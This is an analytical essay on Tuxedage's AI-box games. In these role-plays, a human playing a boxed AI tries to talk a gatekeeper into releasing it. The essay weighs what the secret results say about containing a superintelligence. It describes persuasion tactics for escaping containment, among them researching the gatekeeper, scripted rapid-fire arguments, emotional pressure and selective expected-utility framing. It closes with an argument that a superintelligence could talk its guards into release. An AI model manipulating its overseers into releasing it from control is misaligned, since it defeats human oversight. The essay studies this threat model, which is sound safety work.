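# Tuxedage's AI-box games as evidence about containing a superintelligence

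## What happened in Tuxedage's AI-box games?

An AI box is an isolated computer system meant to keep an artificial intelligence from affecting the world except through a narrow channel, such as text that a person reads. People have proposed boxes for handling an AI much more capable than its makers. If nobody can tell yet whether the AI is safe, the makers could run it on sealed hardware, talk to it, and decide later. In one version of the proposal, called an oracle AI, the AI stays boxed and people use it only to answer questions.

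Either way, there is a person at the other end of the channel, and somebody has the power to open the box. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought this human was the weak point. On a 2002 web page, Yudkowsky imagines two people arguing about it. One proposes sealed hardware with a single line to the programmers. The other answers that a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks faster and better than any human, would talk the programmers into releasing it by making them want to. The first person still insists that you can always just say no, whatever the AI says.

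Yudkowsky had no superhuman AI to test the question on, so he offered to play the part of one. The AI-box game is a timed role-play conducted by text. One person (the AI player) plays a boxed AI and tries to get out. The other (the gatekeeper) can release the AI, but wins by not releasing it. The reasoning is that if a human can persuade a determined gatekeeper to release the AI, something much cleverer than a human probably could too.

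In 2013 a user of LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, played a series of these games under the name Tuxedage. Tuxedage won some and lost some, and wrote about them at unusual length but kept the full conversation logs private. Readers have argued ever since about what the wins prove.

### The standard ruleset

In Yudkowsky's first two games, in March and July 2002, the players agreed only on secrecy and a two-hour minimum. Afterwards he wrote a protocol for anyone else who wanted to try the game, and it became the standard ruleset.

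Under the protocol, the two players announce the game publicly, agree on a time, and meet in a private text channel. They also agree on a sum that the AI player will pay the gatekeeper if the AI is still in the box at the end. That sum is an outside stake, meaning real money or reputation that a player gains or loses by the result, rather than something at stake in the story. The protocol allows no other material stakes, so the AI player can't offer the gatekeeper $100 to open the box or hire someone to threaten them. Inside the story, the AI player may do almost anything, including lie, make extravagant promises, and ignore the usual ethics of persuasion.

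The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the minimum time is up, and Yudkowsky recommends at least two hours. The gatekeeper may resist however they like, with good arguments, bad arguments, flat refusal, or by dropping out of character. They can't stall by demanding things that a human playing the AI can't produce. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and the cure is real within the story. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. The AI player also decides how the fictional AI came to exist and what any test of it shows. The gatekeeper may ignore all of this, but must decide without consulting anyone else.

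To win, the AI player must get the gatekeeper to release the AI voluntarily. Tricking them into typing "you are out" in answer to another question doesn't count, and neither does getting them to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. The AI player loses if time runs out first, although play can continue for as long as the gatekeeper is willing to keep talking. The AI player may also concede early. Afterwards the two players report only who won, unless both agree to say more. Yudkowsky wanted this rule partly so that onlookers couldn't read the winning argument and declare that it would never have worked on them.

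The gatekeeper can win by typing "no" for two hours, while the AI player can decide most of the facts of the story. Players have varied the details of the game. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a later gatekeeper describes playing against a housemate over the chat service Discord, from separate rooms so that only text passed between them.

Yudkowsky won both of the 2002 games, against Nathan Russell with $10 at stake and against David McFadzean with $20. At that time he would only play people who advocated boxing a superhuman AI and who said they couldn't imagine how one might persuade them. Then people who were mostly curious began offering him thousands of dollars. He played three more games at higher stakes, winning the first and losing the next two, for a total of three wins and two losses. He then stopped, saying that he didn't like the person he turned into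 when he started to lose. Yudkowsky describes such results as "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right.

### The five games Tuxedage described

Tuxedage's 2013 reports cover five games in some detail. The six-hour figure for the first comes from SoundLogic, a later opponent.

| Opponent | Tuxedage's role | Length | Money | Result for Tuxedage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixedNuts (also called Leotal) | AI player | about 6 hours | none reported | loss |
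| Fjoelsvider | gatekeeper | 1 hour 20 minutes; 7,066 words | none reported | win |
| SoundLogic | AI player | not reported | $20 to play, $40 more for a win | win |
| Alexei | AI player | 2 hours 30 minutes; about 13,000 words | $300 to play, $750 for a win | loss |
| Anonymous | AI player | 5 hours; 17,000 words | $300 to play, $750 for a win | loss |

Tuxedage played MixedNuts in January. MixedNuts had expected a battle of wits for bragging rights, and did not let the AI out, but afterwards called the experience emotionally wrecking. Tuxedage took the loss so badly that he announced he would never play again.

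Seven months later, Tuxedage played twice more and reported both games in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, though the two wins were very different. In one, he played gatekeeper against Fjoelsvider, a regular in the LessWrong chat channel who believed that escaping was easy and wanted to test that belief. They used the standard ruleset, and Tuxedage did not prepare. Halfway through, he began to wonder whether he could persuade the AI to stay in the box. He succeeded, and Fjoelsvider conceded with forty minutes left. The game's only evidence about gatekeepers is that one held out.

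SoundLogic, the opponent who matters most for the later argument, was a stranger to Tuxedage. He had won every previous game he played as gatekeeper and wanted to win again. From what he knew of Tuxedage, he put his chance of losing at 1%, then raised it to 10% after hearing stories about the earlier games.

Tuxedage changed the rules for this game. He interpreted the standard ruleset as allowing a gatekeeper to type "k" after every message without taking it in, or to spend the two hours on Facebook. The Tuxedage ruleset requires the gatekeeper to read and answer what the AI player writes, and it bans multitasking. In the comments under the post, Tuxedage said he had designed it to favour the AI player slightly.

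Tuxedage prepared extensively. He describes researching SoundLogic's opinions and personality, partly through other people, and then brainstorming for a few hours over several sittings. He came away with a script of 30 to 40 possible approaches, some logical and some emotional, and expected to have time for seven or eight. He chose and ordered them to reinforce one another. He needed the script because he planned to put arguments to SoundLogic faster than SoundLogic could think them through, which he compared to speed chess. The new rule that gatekeepers must reply helped him do this.

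Tuxedage was so nervous that his typing suffered, and about halfway through he dropped an approach that was working and improvised another. SoundLogic said afterwards that he had been close to giving in, and that the switch broke his immersion. He still gave in later, before Tuxedage reached the material he was saving for last. Tuxedage then talked with SoundLogic for nearly as long as the game had lasted, to make sure he was all right. SoundLogic said the manipulation was well worth $40.

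Tuxedage at first believed that only Yudkowsky had won as the AI player before him. A reader pointed out an earlier win by someone else under the standard ruleset, and Tuxedage accepted the correction.

### Two losses at higher stakes

Tuxedage received many challenges after the SoundLogic game, and he kept raising his price to discourage them. He then accepted the two highest bidders to find out whether his single win had been luck, and lost to both.

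Alexei had called the whole thing "weak sauce" in the comments and couldn't see why anyone found it hard to say no. Before the game he gave Tuxedage a 2% chance of winning, while Tuxedage gave himself 90%. But once his money was committed, Alexei started to worry that the AI player could simply declare that the AI had been built with impossibly good safeguards, or that it had an algorithm that compels anyone who sees it to open the box. They tried various fixes, including a backstory in which the gatekeeper finds the computer in a desert, and eventually made one large change to the Tuxedage ruleset by letting the gatekeeper decide the facts of the story instead of the AI player. If the AI player argued that 150,000 people would die for every day the AI stayed boxed, Alexei could answer that nobody dies in this world.

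Alexei held out, though he said he came close to losing a couple of times. Tuxedage mainly blamed himself for misreading Alexei's personality, despite already knowing him a little. He also regretted that Alexei had to leave as soon as the time was up. The rules allowed Tuxedage to continue for as long as Alexei kept talking, and he suspected he would have won, though there is no way to check that. He did not use the rule change as an excuse, because he had thought beforehand that it would reduce his chances very little.

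The second gatekeeper, who stayed anonymous, gave Tuxedage less than a 1% chance of winning and had prepared more carefully than any of the others. This player had read Tuxedage's earlier posts, knew how much he depended on a script, and used some deception to throw him off it. Tuxedage suspected nothing until halfway through and understood what was happening only near the end, when he could no longer follow his planned sequence. He kept the gatekeeper talking while he tried to recover, which may be part of why the game lasted five hours.

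This game also seems to have been close. The gatekeeper had planned to steer the conversation towards topics that were easy not to take seriously, and for a long time this worked. Then Tuxedage made a move that forced them to care about the discussion. They said they recognised what he was doing just in time, and might well have given in if his earlier posts had been less detailed. Tuxedage agreed that he lost because he had published so much about his general approach. He raised his price to $3,000 to play and another $3,000 for a win, hoping nobody would pay it.

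### The disputed tally

Later updates put Tuxedage's final record at "3 wins and 3 losses". The losses were to MixedNuts, Alexei and the anonymous gatekeeper. It is unclear whether the wins include the game against Fjoelsvider, which Tuxedage won as gatekeeper.

Tuxedage must have been counting his win over Fjoelsvider at the start of September, when he wrote that he had won twice. By the end of that month he was referring to "all four games", which is the right number only if the Fjoelsvider game is left out. A note added later to his report of the two losses mentions one more win, over a gatekeeper who also wanted to stay anonymous. With the wins over SoundLogic and Fjoelsvider, that makes three. But his note dated 30 December 2013 mentions two wins besides those over SoundLogic and Fjoelsvider and still gives a total of three, which is correct only if the Fjoelsvider win is not counted.

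The second reading seems somewhat more likely. The note about the single extra win calls it "a second game", which could mean the second since the losses. A comment under Tuxedage's post on the SoundLogic game also reports a win as AI player, over Skype, against a gatekeeper called DEA7TH. If Tuxedage wrote it, the three wins would be against SoundLogic, DEA7TH and the later anonymous gatekeeper, and the accounts would be consistent. But it is uncertain who wrote the comment, and the matching count is not enough reason to credit him with that game.

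Tuxedage won either two of five games or three of six as the AI player. Only the win over SoundLogic has a detailed write-up. For the rest, there is little more than a one-line mention.

After the two losses, Tuxedage wasn't sure whether he was good at the game and had lost because of handicaps and bad circumstances, or whether he had got lucky once and his opponents were exaggerating an experience they had paid for. He had been far more confident at the beginning. After losing to MixedNuts, and before he had won any games as the AI player, he wrote that winning was "actually ridiculously easy, and a lot easier than most people assume".

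## Can the results be trusted when the conversations are secret?

Nearly everything outsiders know about Tuxedage's games comes from the players, so readers have to decide how far to believe reports of conversations they can't see. Players have given several reasons for the secrecy, some better than others.

### Why players keep the logs private

A commenter under Tuxedage's report of the SoundLogic game pointed out that the AI player might well have tried a different tactic against a different gatekeeper, which undercuts the response Yudkowsky feared, "that would never have worked on me." Tuxedage said he had tailored a high share of his arguments to SoundLogic, so it wouldn't mean much if they failed to persuade another reader.

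Players also want to protect their privacy. Yudkowsky's protocol mentions that the AI player might be embarrassed by their trickery and the gatekeeper by their obstinacy. An AI player who has set ethics aside may target the gatekeeper's personal weaknesses, and the gatekeeper may not want strangers to read about them.

Another worry is that publication would change how people play. In the comments on *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, one of the two players wrote that the conversation would have gone differently without an expectation of privacy. Another commenter thought that an AI player would hold back in front of an audience, while the gatekeeper would do almost anything to avoid becoming known as the sucker who let the AI out. In *AI box*, a LessWrong discussion thread, someone made a similar point but saw it as an advantage that secrecy gives the AI player. That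 seems right, and it complicates this argument for secrecy. Whoever guards a real boxed AI would presumably expect colleagues to read the transcript, so a secret game may test a gatekeeper who is easier to persuade.

Some of the methods might also hurt people. SoundLogic said that one tactic Tuxedage had held in reserve would have left him seriously upset for a long time. It is less clear that reading about it would upset anyone, but a reader could copy it.

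Tuxedage also had a competitive reason for keeping the logs secret, since the anonymous gatekeeper had used his earlier posts to beat him. He turned down the small sums that readers offered for the SoundLogic log.

### The case for publishing

Some readers in 2013 complained that testimony without a log persuades only people who already think boxing is hopeless. Everyone else sees a pseudonymous user reporting an astonishing result from a private game. That user also has a motive to exaggerate, because they want the public to take the danger of failing gatekeepers seriously. One commenter suspected that the players kept their logs secret because the winning arguments looked weak in retrospect.

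A more interesting objection, also from the SoundLogic thread, is that people normally argue against giving anyone a dangerous power by describing how it would go wrong. Plenty of people accept that absolute power corrupts while believing that they personally would resist. It would be absurd to warn that dictators do terrible things but refuse to give examples because listeners would deny being tempted. Similarly, a reader could feel immune to Tuxedage's arguments and still see that others would fall for them. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's main reason for secrecy, because a decision about boxing depends on whether some gatekeeper would give in, and the reader probably won't be the gatekeeper.

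The same commenter wanted future gatekeepers to study the tactics in advance. Another replied that reading a few logs wouldn't immunise anyone, and recommended several years of therapy and many hours of meditation.

### Other explanations for a reported win

Games like these could support the claim that a human playing the AI can sometimes persuade a gatekeeper who is trying to resist (the possibility claim). When a gatekeeper announces that they let the AI out, real persuasion is one of four explanations that fit.

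It seems unlikely that the players invented the results of Tuxedage's games. He reported at least as many losses as wins in the AI role, and two of the losses came within weeks of his celebrated win and undermined his claim to be good at the game. A hoaxer might include some losses for realism, but probably not those two. MixedNuts, SoundLogic and Alexei also described playing him in their own words.

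The AI player might have used a real bribe or threat. Timwi (2011), in *About the AI-Box experiment*, argued that an AI player could threaten to hire a killer, or to tell the gatekeeper's friends that the gatekeeper was a rapist, and that anyone would rather lose a few dollars than face this. A commenter, JGWeissman, replied that the rules forbid such threats, but Timwi, who could not see the chat, saw no reason to assume that the players had obeyed them. Another commenter, XiXiDu, complained that everything depended on Yudkowsky's good faith. TheOtherDave pointed out that even a log could be faked, and that a sufficiently doubtful reader would have to watch a game in person. Yudkowsky wrote in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) that he bribed nobody and won "the hard way".

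The gatekeeper might also have given in to publicise the danger of AI. In the comments under *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Robert Miles set out how an AI player could bring this about:

1. Convince the gatekeeper that somebody will probably build a dangerous superhuman AI, and that no box will hold it.
2. Point out that if the gatekeeper wins this well-known challenge, more people will trust boxes.
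3. Conclude that the harm far outweighs $10, so the gatekeeper should pretend to have lost the argument and never tell anyone why.

Miles expected this to work on him but did not believe Yudkowsky had used it, because it would have broken the spirit of the rules.

Other commenters disagreed about whether such a win would count. christopherj thought it would, since the AI player had still shown that gatekeepers are fallible. Moss_Piglet called it faking an experiment, and compared it to a researcher who doctors evidence that he cloned Sasquatch because he is sure it can be done. ata, replying to a similar theory, said that the appeal it described broke the ban on real-world considerations. JGWeissman then suggested that the AI player could make the appeal in character by having the fictional AI talk about experiments from the early days of AI research. ata conceded that this seemed to be within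 the rules, but didn't find it very convincing.

Moss_Piglet has the stronger argument. If a gatekeeper surrenders because nothing dangerous is in the box and surrendering might do some good, that is very weak evidence of how a gatekeeper who believes the danger is real would act.

A bare report of a win is almost useless for telling real persuasion from surrender for publicity. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a reader starts out thinking real persuasion is three times as likely as surrender for publicity. A gatekeeper who was really persuaded would admit the loss 95% of the time, and one who gave in for publicity would always announce it. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the other is true, is then 0.95. The reader's odds move only from 3 to 1 to 2.85 to 1. More reports of the same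 kind from similar gatekeepers would not help.

The report is much better evidence that the gatekeeper did not hold out. If only 1% of gatekeepers who held out would claim to have lost, the ratio of real persuasion to holding out is 95 to 1.

### What the checks on Tuxedage's games rule out

Tuxedage expected doubts about the SoundLogic game and asked MixedNuts, his gatekeeper from January, to read the log. MixedNuts confirmed that Tuxedage had reported the result truthfully, kept to the rules, and used no tactic against the general spirit of the game. If MixedNuts was honest and the log was genuine, Tuxedage did not make up the win by himself, and he did not bribe or threaten SoundLogic in the chat.

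That does not cover anything the players may have said to each other elsewhere. MixedNuts also did not say whether Tuxedage had appealed to the publicity value of a win. ata and JGWeissman could not immediately agree on whether such an appeal would break the rules, so a general assurance that the players followed them doesn't show whether Tuxedage made one.

Tuxedage fairly called MixedNuts only a "sorta independent authority". As a former opponent, MixedNuts was well placed to recognise the tactics, most of which Tuxedage described as refined versions of the ones he had used in January. But a sceptic would have picked someone else, because MixedNuts came from the same community and had already told its members how badly the January game had shaken him.

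Alexei did the same job for the anonymous gatekeeper's game. He confirmed that the game had happened and that the players had followed the rules and their spirit. He had scoffed at first, which makes him a slightly better witness, although by the time he checked this game he had played Tuxedage himself and come away impressed. More importantly, Tuxedage lost this game, so Alexei's check makes it unlikely that Tuxedage invented his opponent but can't help show that anyone ever let the AI out. Tuxedage mentions no log reader for his later win over another anonymous gatekeeper.

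SoundLogic's money is also weaker evidence than it looks. Tuxedage gave all the proceeds to MIRI so that nobody could suspect him of quietly handing them back, which makes a private deal less likely. But a gatekeeper who was glad to see MIRI get the money would hardly count it as a loss, so the donation doesn't make the publicity explanation any less likely.

SoundLogic didn't strongly believe in boxing, either. Before the game, he gave a boxed superhuman AI a 70% chance of beating the average person and a 30% chance of beating him. Someone with those views might have welcomed a public win for the AI player. He said he was playing out of curiosity, because he couldn't imagine what sort of argument would move him and thought this a "glaring hole" in his knowledge.

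When readers later asked SoundLogic whether he still stood by letting the AI out, he said that after a fair bit of thought he did not. He compared what had happened to a long phase induced by the game. This is the most useful part of his testimony, because a gatekeeper who had given in on purpose, to raise the alarm, would be more likely to go on defending the decision. But such a gatekeeper might also disown the decision to keep up the pretence, so the answer is only weak evidence that he was persuaded. Real persuasion still seems the most likely explanation of the SoundLogic game, but this conclusion rests more on his own account than on the log check.

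### What happened when someone published a log

A later game allows a rough test of Yudkowsky's argument for secrecy. In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, pinkgothic (2015) described winning as the AI player under the Tuxedage ruleset after two hours and 32 minutes. The gatekeeper, Tarwedge, was a regular role-playing partner who had put the AI player's chances at 0%. With Tarwedge's consent, pinkgothic posted the log, including a section the two reconstructed from memory after Tarwedge's computer restarted.

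In the top-rated comment, a reader called entirelyuseless began as Yudkowsky had predicted, by saying that they "would never do what the Gatekeeper did here" if worried that the AI might be unfriendly. But entirelyuseless went on to call the game very convincing evidence that somebody would let a boxed AI out. Another reader, lmm, still couldn't believe the result but accepted that it seemed real, which lmm would not do for unpublished games. A third reader, anon85, said that releasing logs did far more to make an escape seem plausible than withholding them.

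The predicted reaction did appear, but it did little damage. The evidence is one short thread on a site where many readers already worried about AI, and a more hostile audience might have stopped at "I would never". Still, the thread counts against the idea that publishing a winning argument mainly reassures people.

Publication also allowed more specific criticism. Alexandra Surdina, a colleague of pinkgothic's and a LessWrong member, reviewed the game as a neutral third party. She found nothing to disqualify it, but noticed that the players had agreed beforehand that competent people had built the AI, which might have made Tarwedge more trusting. She doubted that this had decided the result and still counted the game as a win. She and pinkgothic agreed that the rules should supply a neutral backstory. Outsiders can't criticize the SoundLogic game in this way, because the public knows only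 that MixedNuts found no violation.

The published log contains assurances that pinkgothic would not publish it. The two players later agreed to publish it, so readers can see a conversation that both players had expected to stay private. Other players could do the same, but the most painful conversations would probably stay secret, and those may be the ones in which the AI player pushed hardest.

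### Checking a game without publishing it

A commenter under *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* suggested a compromise for players who won't release a log: with both players' permission, a trusted third party would read it and publicly answer a few set questions. These would include whether the AI player offered the gatekeeper a reward outside the story, and whether the gatekeeper gave in to spread the word about AI safety. Each answer could be as short as "true", "false" or "in between".

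This would be a real improvement on a general assurance, with little loss of privacy. To continue the earlier illustration, suppose a log reader would find no sign of a publicity motive in 90% of games won by real persuasion, and in 30% of games that the gatekeeper gave up for publicity. The second figure is well above zero because a gatekeeper can decide to give in without typing why. Finding no sign would then have a likelihood ratio of 3, and the odds of real persuasion would rise from 2.85 to 1 to about 8.6 to 1.

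Who reads the conversations also matters. One commenter in 2013 hoped for a group of judges who would go through all the results together and speak for them. A would-be gatekeeper who later offered a large bet suggested a referee from the LessWrong community whom both players accepted. Sceptics would have more reason to trust the verdict if at least one judge believed boxing works.

Outsiders can't observe a gatekeeper's motives directly, but they can ask about them before the game. On Yudkowsky's 2002 page, the cryptographer Hal Finney recommends letting third parties question the gatekeeper in public beforehand, suggest reasons for keeping the AI in, and publish the transcript. He wanted outsiders to see how firmly the gatekeeper had decided to keep the AI in, so that a change of mind would be more impressive. The questioners could also ask whether the gatekeeper wants the public to worry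 more about AI. A gatekeeper who clearly didn't would have much less reason to lose on purpose.

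## Do a few games between willing players show how easily people give in?

One real win is enough to show that a gatekeeper can be persuaded to let the AI out. If Tuxedage really persuaded SoundLogic, his later losses don't change that. The public log of pinkgothic's game supports the same claim.

Somebody choosing a guard for a real boxed AI would also want to know whether one person in two would give in or one in a thousand. Estimating how often people in general would give in requires a fair sample.

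### How much six games can measure

Even if Tuxedage had picked his gatekeepers at random from the general public, his games would be too few to estimate his win rate precisely. He won either three of six games as the AI player or two of five. An exact 95% confidence interval excludes a win rate only if that rate would produce a result at least as high as his, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time. The interval runs from about 12% to 88% for three wins in six, and from about 5% to 85% for two in five.

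Tuxedage's true win rate could be anywhere from one game in eight to seven in eight. He would have to play roughly 100 games to pin it down to within ten percentage points either way. Even then, the figure would only measure how people hold up against Tuxedage, who prepared much harder than most people who play the AI.

The results are more informative about Tuxedage's confidence. He gave himself a 90% chance of winning against Alexei and 85% against the anonymous gatekeeper. If both forecasts were right and the games were independent, he had a 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% chance of losing both. The gatekeepers put his chances of winning at 2% and below 1%, which makes two losses about 97% likely. The likelihood ratio favours their forecasts by roughly 65 to 1.

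Tuxedage made the 90% forecast before he and Alexei changed the rules. But even if the change cut his chance of winning to 50%, he would have lost both games only 7.5% of the time, so he was probably overconfident. He was more cautious in the report of the SoundLogic game, where he wrote that gatekeepers should win by default and that any exception is a statistical anomaly.

### Do the near misses count?

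The two gatekeepers who won did so narrowly, and neither felt vindicated. Alexei became convinced that he would have lost under the unmodified rules. The anonymous gatekeeper had played to prove that winning as gatekeeper was trivial, and said the game had refuted that. After the games, Tuxedage asked both how likely he was to beat an average person. Alexei said 80% and the anonymous gatekeeper said 90%, the same figure SoundLogic had given.

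These accounts deserve some weight. Alexei had publicly mocked the game, so praising his opponent was probably uncomfortable. He had also looked into other people's games before playing, and thought most of the AI players had been insincere or hadn't tried very hard. If so, their losses don't show much about how gatekeepers cope with a serious attempt. But someone who says "I nearly gave in" is guessing what they would have done under slightly more pressure. The figures for the average person are also guesses, since none of the three had seen Tuxedage play against anyone like that.

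Tuxedage couldn't decide whether his results came from skill or from luck helped by what he called "post-purchase rationalization", and he left the question to his readers.

The results best fit a moderate win rate. In the four games he described playing as the AI, Tuxedage lost, won, then lost twice. The probability of that sequence is less than 0.1% for a player with a 90% chance of winning each game, about 2% for one with a 2% chance, and about 11% for one with a 25% chance. The comparison favors 25% unfairly because that is the rate that best fits these four games, and his later wins would raise the estimate. Still, he was probably less skilled than he thought before the losses and more persuasive than his opponents expected.

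### Who volunteers to be a gatekeeper

Tuxedage's opponents were volunteers, and at least three of them paid to play. SoundLogic said that curiosity would have made it hard for him to ignore the AI even under the standard ruleset. In response, a commenter on Tuxedage's report of the SoundLogic game pointed out that people without much curiosity are unlikely to play, let alone pay. A curious gatekeeper keeps listening, which gives the AI player more chances.

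Other commenters in that thread thought LessWrong readers were unusually easy targets. One wondered if they were too capable of taking arguments seriously, a problem the commenter said most people, including most AI researchers, thankfully don't have. Another suggested that an AI player might exploit many readers' attempts to decide by expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The full sums for keeping the AI in and for letting it out are endless, so the player can choose to mention only the bad outcomes of keeping it in and the good outcomes of letting it out. A gatekeeper who calculates from those outcomes alone will eventually open the box, while someone who never learned to reason this way would be unmoved.

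The reply was that so-called reasonable people would fall for something else, such as the argument that it is unchristian or illiberal to imprison a being that has done nothing wrong. In pinkgothic's winning game, the fictional AI mainly wanted to get out of a cramped box, and people can sympathize with that without knowing any decision theory. The reply seems right that outsiders could have weaknesses of their own, but it doesn't make it plausible that they would give in equally often.

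There is almost no evidence about how people outside LessWrong would play. One commenter recalled a blogger who had tried the game on several of them. In this account, everyone let the AI out except a fundamentalist Christian woman, who thought the whole field of AI was immoral and refused to discuss release past a certain point. The commenter called this memory "extremely fallible", and it is too unreliable to count as evidence.

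Tuxedage could partly answer the charge that he had beaten an easy opponent, because SoundLogic had won every earlier game as gatekeeper. That record makes the win more impressive and strengthens the claim that a gatekeeper can be persuaded to give in. But it doesn't support the claim about how often gatekeepers give in, because Tuxedage's tally leaves out those earlier gatekeeper wins.

Tuxedage conceded that, unlike Yudkowsky, he had played people who already believed a real AI could beat them, so he wasn't sure he had changed anything. Before their games, Alexei put the chance of losing to an oracle AI at 99%, the anonymous gatekeeper at 50% and SoundLogic at 30%. Alexei held out and SoundLogic gave in, so the games don't support the idea that this belief makes gatekeepers more likely to give in, though three people can't settle the matter.

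For comparison, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered online experiments. When participants arrived, a web application randomly assigned each of them to a persuader or to a control conversation with an AI about a neutral topic. Some participants assigned to a human went unmatched because no human persuader was free, but this did not change whom the researchers analysed. The software blocked pasting and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply.

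Tuxedage, by contrast, researched SoundLogic in advance and arrived with a script. The participants in the 2026 experiments had agreed to take part, so they weren't a perfect sample of the public either. They also weren't guarding anything. But the persuaders could not choose their targets, and the researchers could not quietly drop people who were hard to reach.

### The games nobody writes up

A gatekeeper who wins by typing "no" for two hours has little to report. In the comments under *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a reader who had "predictably" won as gatekeeper wondered whether such wins go unreported. Another reader mentioned easily beating a friend in about 2015. In the 2013 thread, a gatekeeper announced a second win in one line and asked for more opponents.

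Selective reporting could distort the record badly. Suppose the AI player wins 10 of 100 games. If players write up all 10 of those wins but only 10 of the 90 gatekeeper wins, a reader will conclude that gatekeepers give in half the time.

Published logs, by contrast, mostly show the gatekeeper winning. A commenter under Tuxedage's report knew of at least four or five, and the gatekeeper had won every one. This would be expected if winning AI players keep their methods secret. Neither the logs nor the write-ups give a usable estimate of how often gatekeepers give in.

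Players following Yudkowsky's protocol are supposed to announce the game in advance, which is a partial remedy. lessdazed, a LessWrong user who planned several games as the AI player, went further and collected statements from the gatekeepers beforehand, including estimates of how persuasive a human and a superhuman AI would be. In the first game, Normal_Anomaly kept the AI in the box. They had wagered 50 points of karma, the site's measure of reputation, but halved the wager because the outcome had depended on details nobody had specified.

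### Does real money keep the box shut?

One reader quoted in *Shut up and do the impossible!* couldn't see why anyone would take the AI player seriously with $10 at stake, but $10 clearly wasn't enough to stop people from giving in. After Tuxedage's two losses, a commenter considered his games alongside Yudkowsky's and suggested that the AI player's chances fall to zero once a nontrivial sum is at stake. The commenter added that perhaps SoundLogic had given up his $40 out of respect for a well-played game.

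Here are the eleven games played by Yudkowsky, Tuxedage, pinkgothic and Ra (the housemate in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*) for which the rough stakes are known.

| Money riding on the result | AI player won | Gatekeeper won |
|---|---|---|
| None reported, or up to $40 | 5 (Russell, McFadzean, SoundLogic, Tarwedge, datawitch) | 1 (MixedNuts) |
| Hundreds or thousands of dollars | 1 (Carl Shulman) | 4 (Russell Wallace, D. Alex, Alexei, anonymous) |

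The pattern is striking for so few games, but if money made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the commenter's theory would still come up about 7% of the time. The type of stake also changed. According to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*, Yudkowsky's first two gatekeepers stood to lose no money, while later opponents bet up to $5,000 against him.

The one exception may support the theory. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, lost the first of Yudkowsky's three high-stakes games. He later wrote that he had intended to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a meaningful outside motive to win, whether money or status. He also thought that the win had made Yudkowsky overconfident and led him to accept the other two games, which Yudkowsky lost. Yudkowsky said that higher-stakes games were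 hard.

But unreported games could produce much of this pattern. When thousands of dollars are at stake, players are more likely to report the game whoever wins, whereas they report a casual game mainly when the result is surprising. If four low-stakes gatekeeper wins went unreported, the AI's record at low stakes would be five wins in ten games rather than five in six.

Other things changed along with the money. Alexei decided the facts of the story, and the anonymous gatekeeper had studied Tuxedage's earlier posts. These explanations are not entirely separate from the money, because Alexei asked for different rules only after he had staked his. The money may have worked by making him prepare, in which case a guard could get the same benefit without a bet.

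It is also unclear how much the money meant to Alexei. His stake was going to MIRI, and one reader pointed out that anyone who already donates there can play for free with money they would have given anyway. He probably had more to lose in reputation than in money, after scoffing in public.

Some LessWrong commenters thought that outside stakes spoil the test. Within the story, a gatekeeper might become convinced that releasing the AI is best for the world, but a bet would still give them a reason to refuse. These commenters thought the most realistic game has no money in it, provided the gatekeeper can really play the part. Someone objected that the stakes with a real AI would be enormous. Shulman agreed, but noted that those stakes would also give a real guard positive incentives to release the AI.

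A cash bet pushes the gatekeeper only towards refusal, so the high-stakes games probably understate how tempting release could be. The low-stakes games probably overstate how easily people open the box, because a gatekeeper with nothing to lose can give in for the sake of a good story.

### A later loss and an offer of 10 to 1

The low-stakes game that datawitch lost to Ra in 2024 has this weakness, among others. It seems to be the most recent game that players have reported in any detail. datawitch had thought it impossible to lose to someone of roughly equal ability, and did not prepare. The game ran well past two hours, and datawitch gave in after about four.

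In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, datawitch explains that $20 doesn't matter to a well-paid software engineer, and that an amount that did would have been too much for Ra. The two did not announce the game publicly, though datawitch told a few friends and agreed with Ra to post about it afterwards. Ra also knew datawitch well. Tuxedage had advised against playing friends, partly because a friend can tailor arguments better and the gatekeeper will feel more sympathy. datawitch already believed that a real superintelligence would get out, but says they played to win.

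The game further supports the possibility claim, and it adds to the evidence that confident gatekeepers can be wrong about themselves. SoundLogic, Tarwedge and datawitch were all confident they would hold out, and all three lost. Confident gatekeepers who won easily may never have written about it, so these cases don't show how often such people are wrong. But Alexei sensibly concluded from his own game that failing to imagine a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate whether one exists.

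Several readers of datawitch's post were still sure that they would win. One thought that gatekeepers lose because they don't really care about keeping the AI in, and offered to bet between $10,000 and $100,000 of their own money at 10 to 1 against the AI player. A second reader offered $10,000 at the same odds. The AI player would break even with about a 9% chance of winning. The first reader predicted that nobody would accept. Another commenter, who had claimed to know lots of ways to manipulate someone, admitted after the bets were offered that they didn't really expect to manage it.

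An AI player's refusal to bet would be weak evidence that their chance of winning is below 9%. Someone with a 15% chance would make money on average but would still lose $1,000 most of the time, after hours of unpleasant work, and Ra could hardly afford that. The bet would also change what the game measures, because a gatekeeper who came to believe that the fictional AI deserved its freedom would still have to pay $10,000 to release it.

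## What can a human player's win say about containing a superintelligence?

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need gatekeepers to give in often. It runs roughly like this:

1. A human AI player sometimes persuades a resisting gatekeeper within a few hours, using only text.
2. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would be more persuasive than that player and would have longer to try.
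3. So a superintelligence could persuade at least some of the people who might guard it.
4. A guard who might open the box is not a reliable barrier, because nobody may be able to undo the release.

The games are evidence only for step 1. Step 4 also depends on how often the guard has to say no. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a guard has a 1% chance of giving in on any working day. Over a year of 250 working days, the chance of giving in at least once is 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92%. With a daily chance of 0.1%, it is still 22%. These calculations treat the days as independent, which probably overstates the danger, since a guard who has held out for six months is likely to be hard to persuade, although the AI would have spent those six months learning about the guard.

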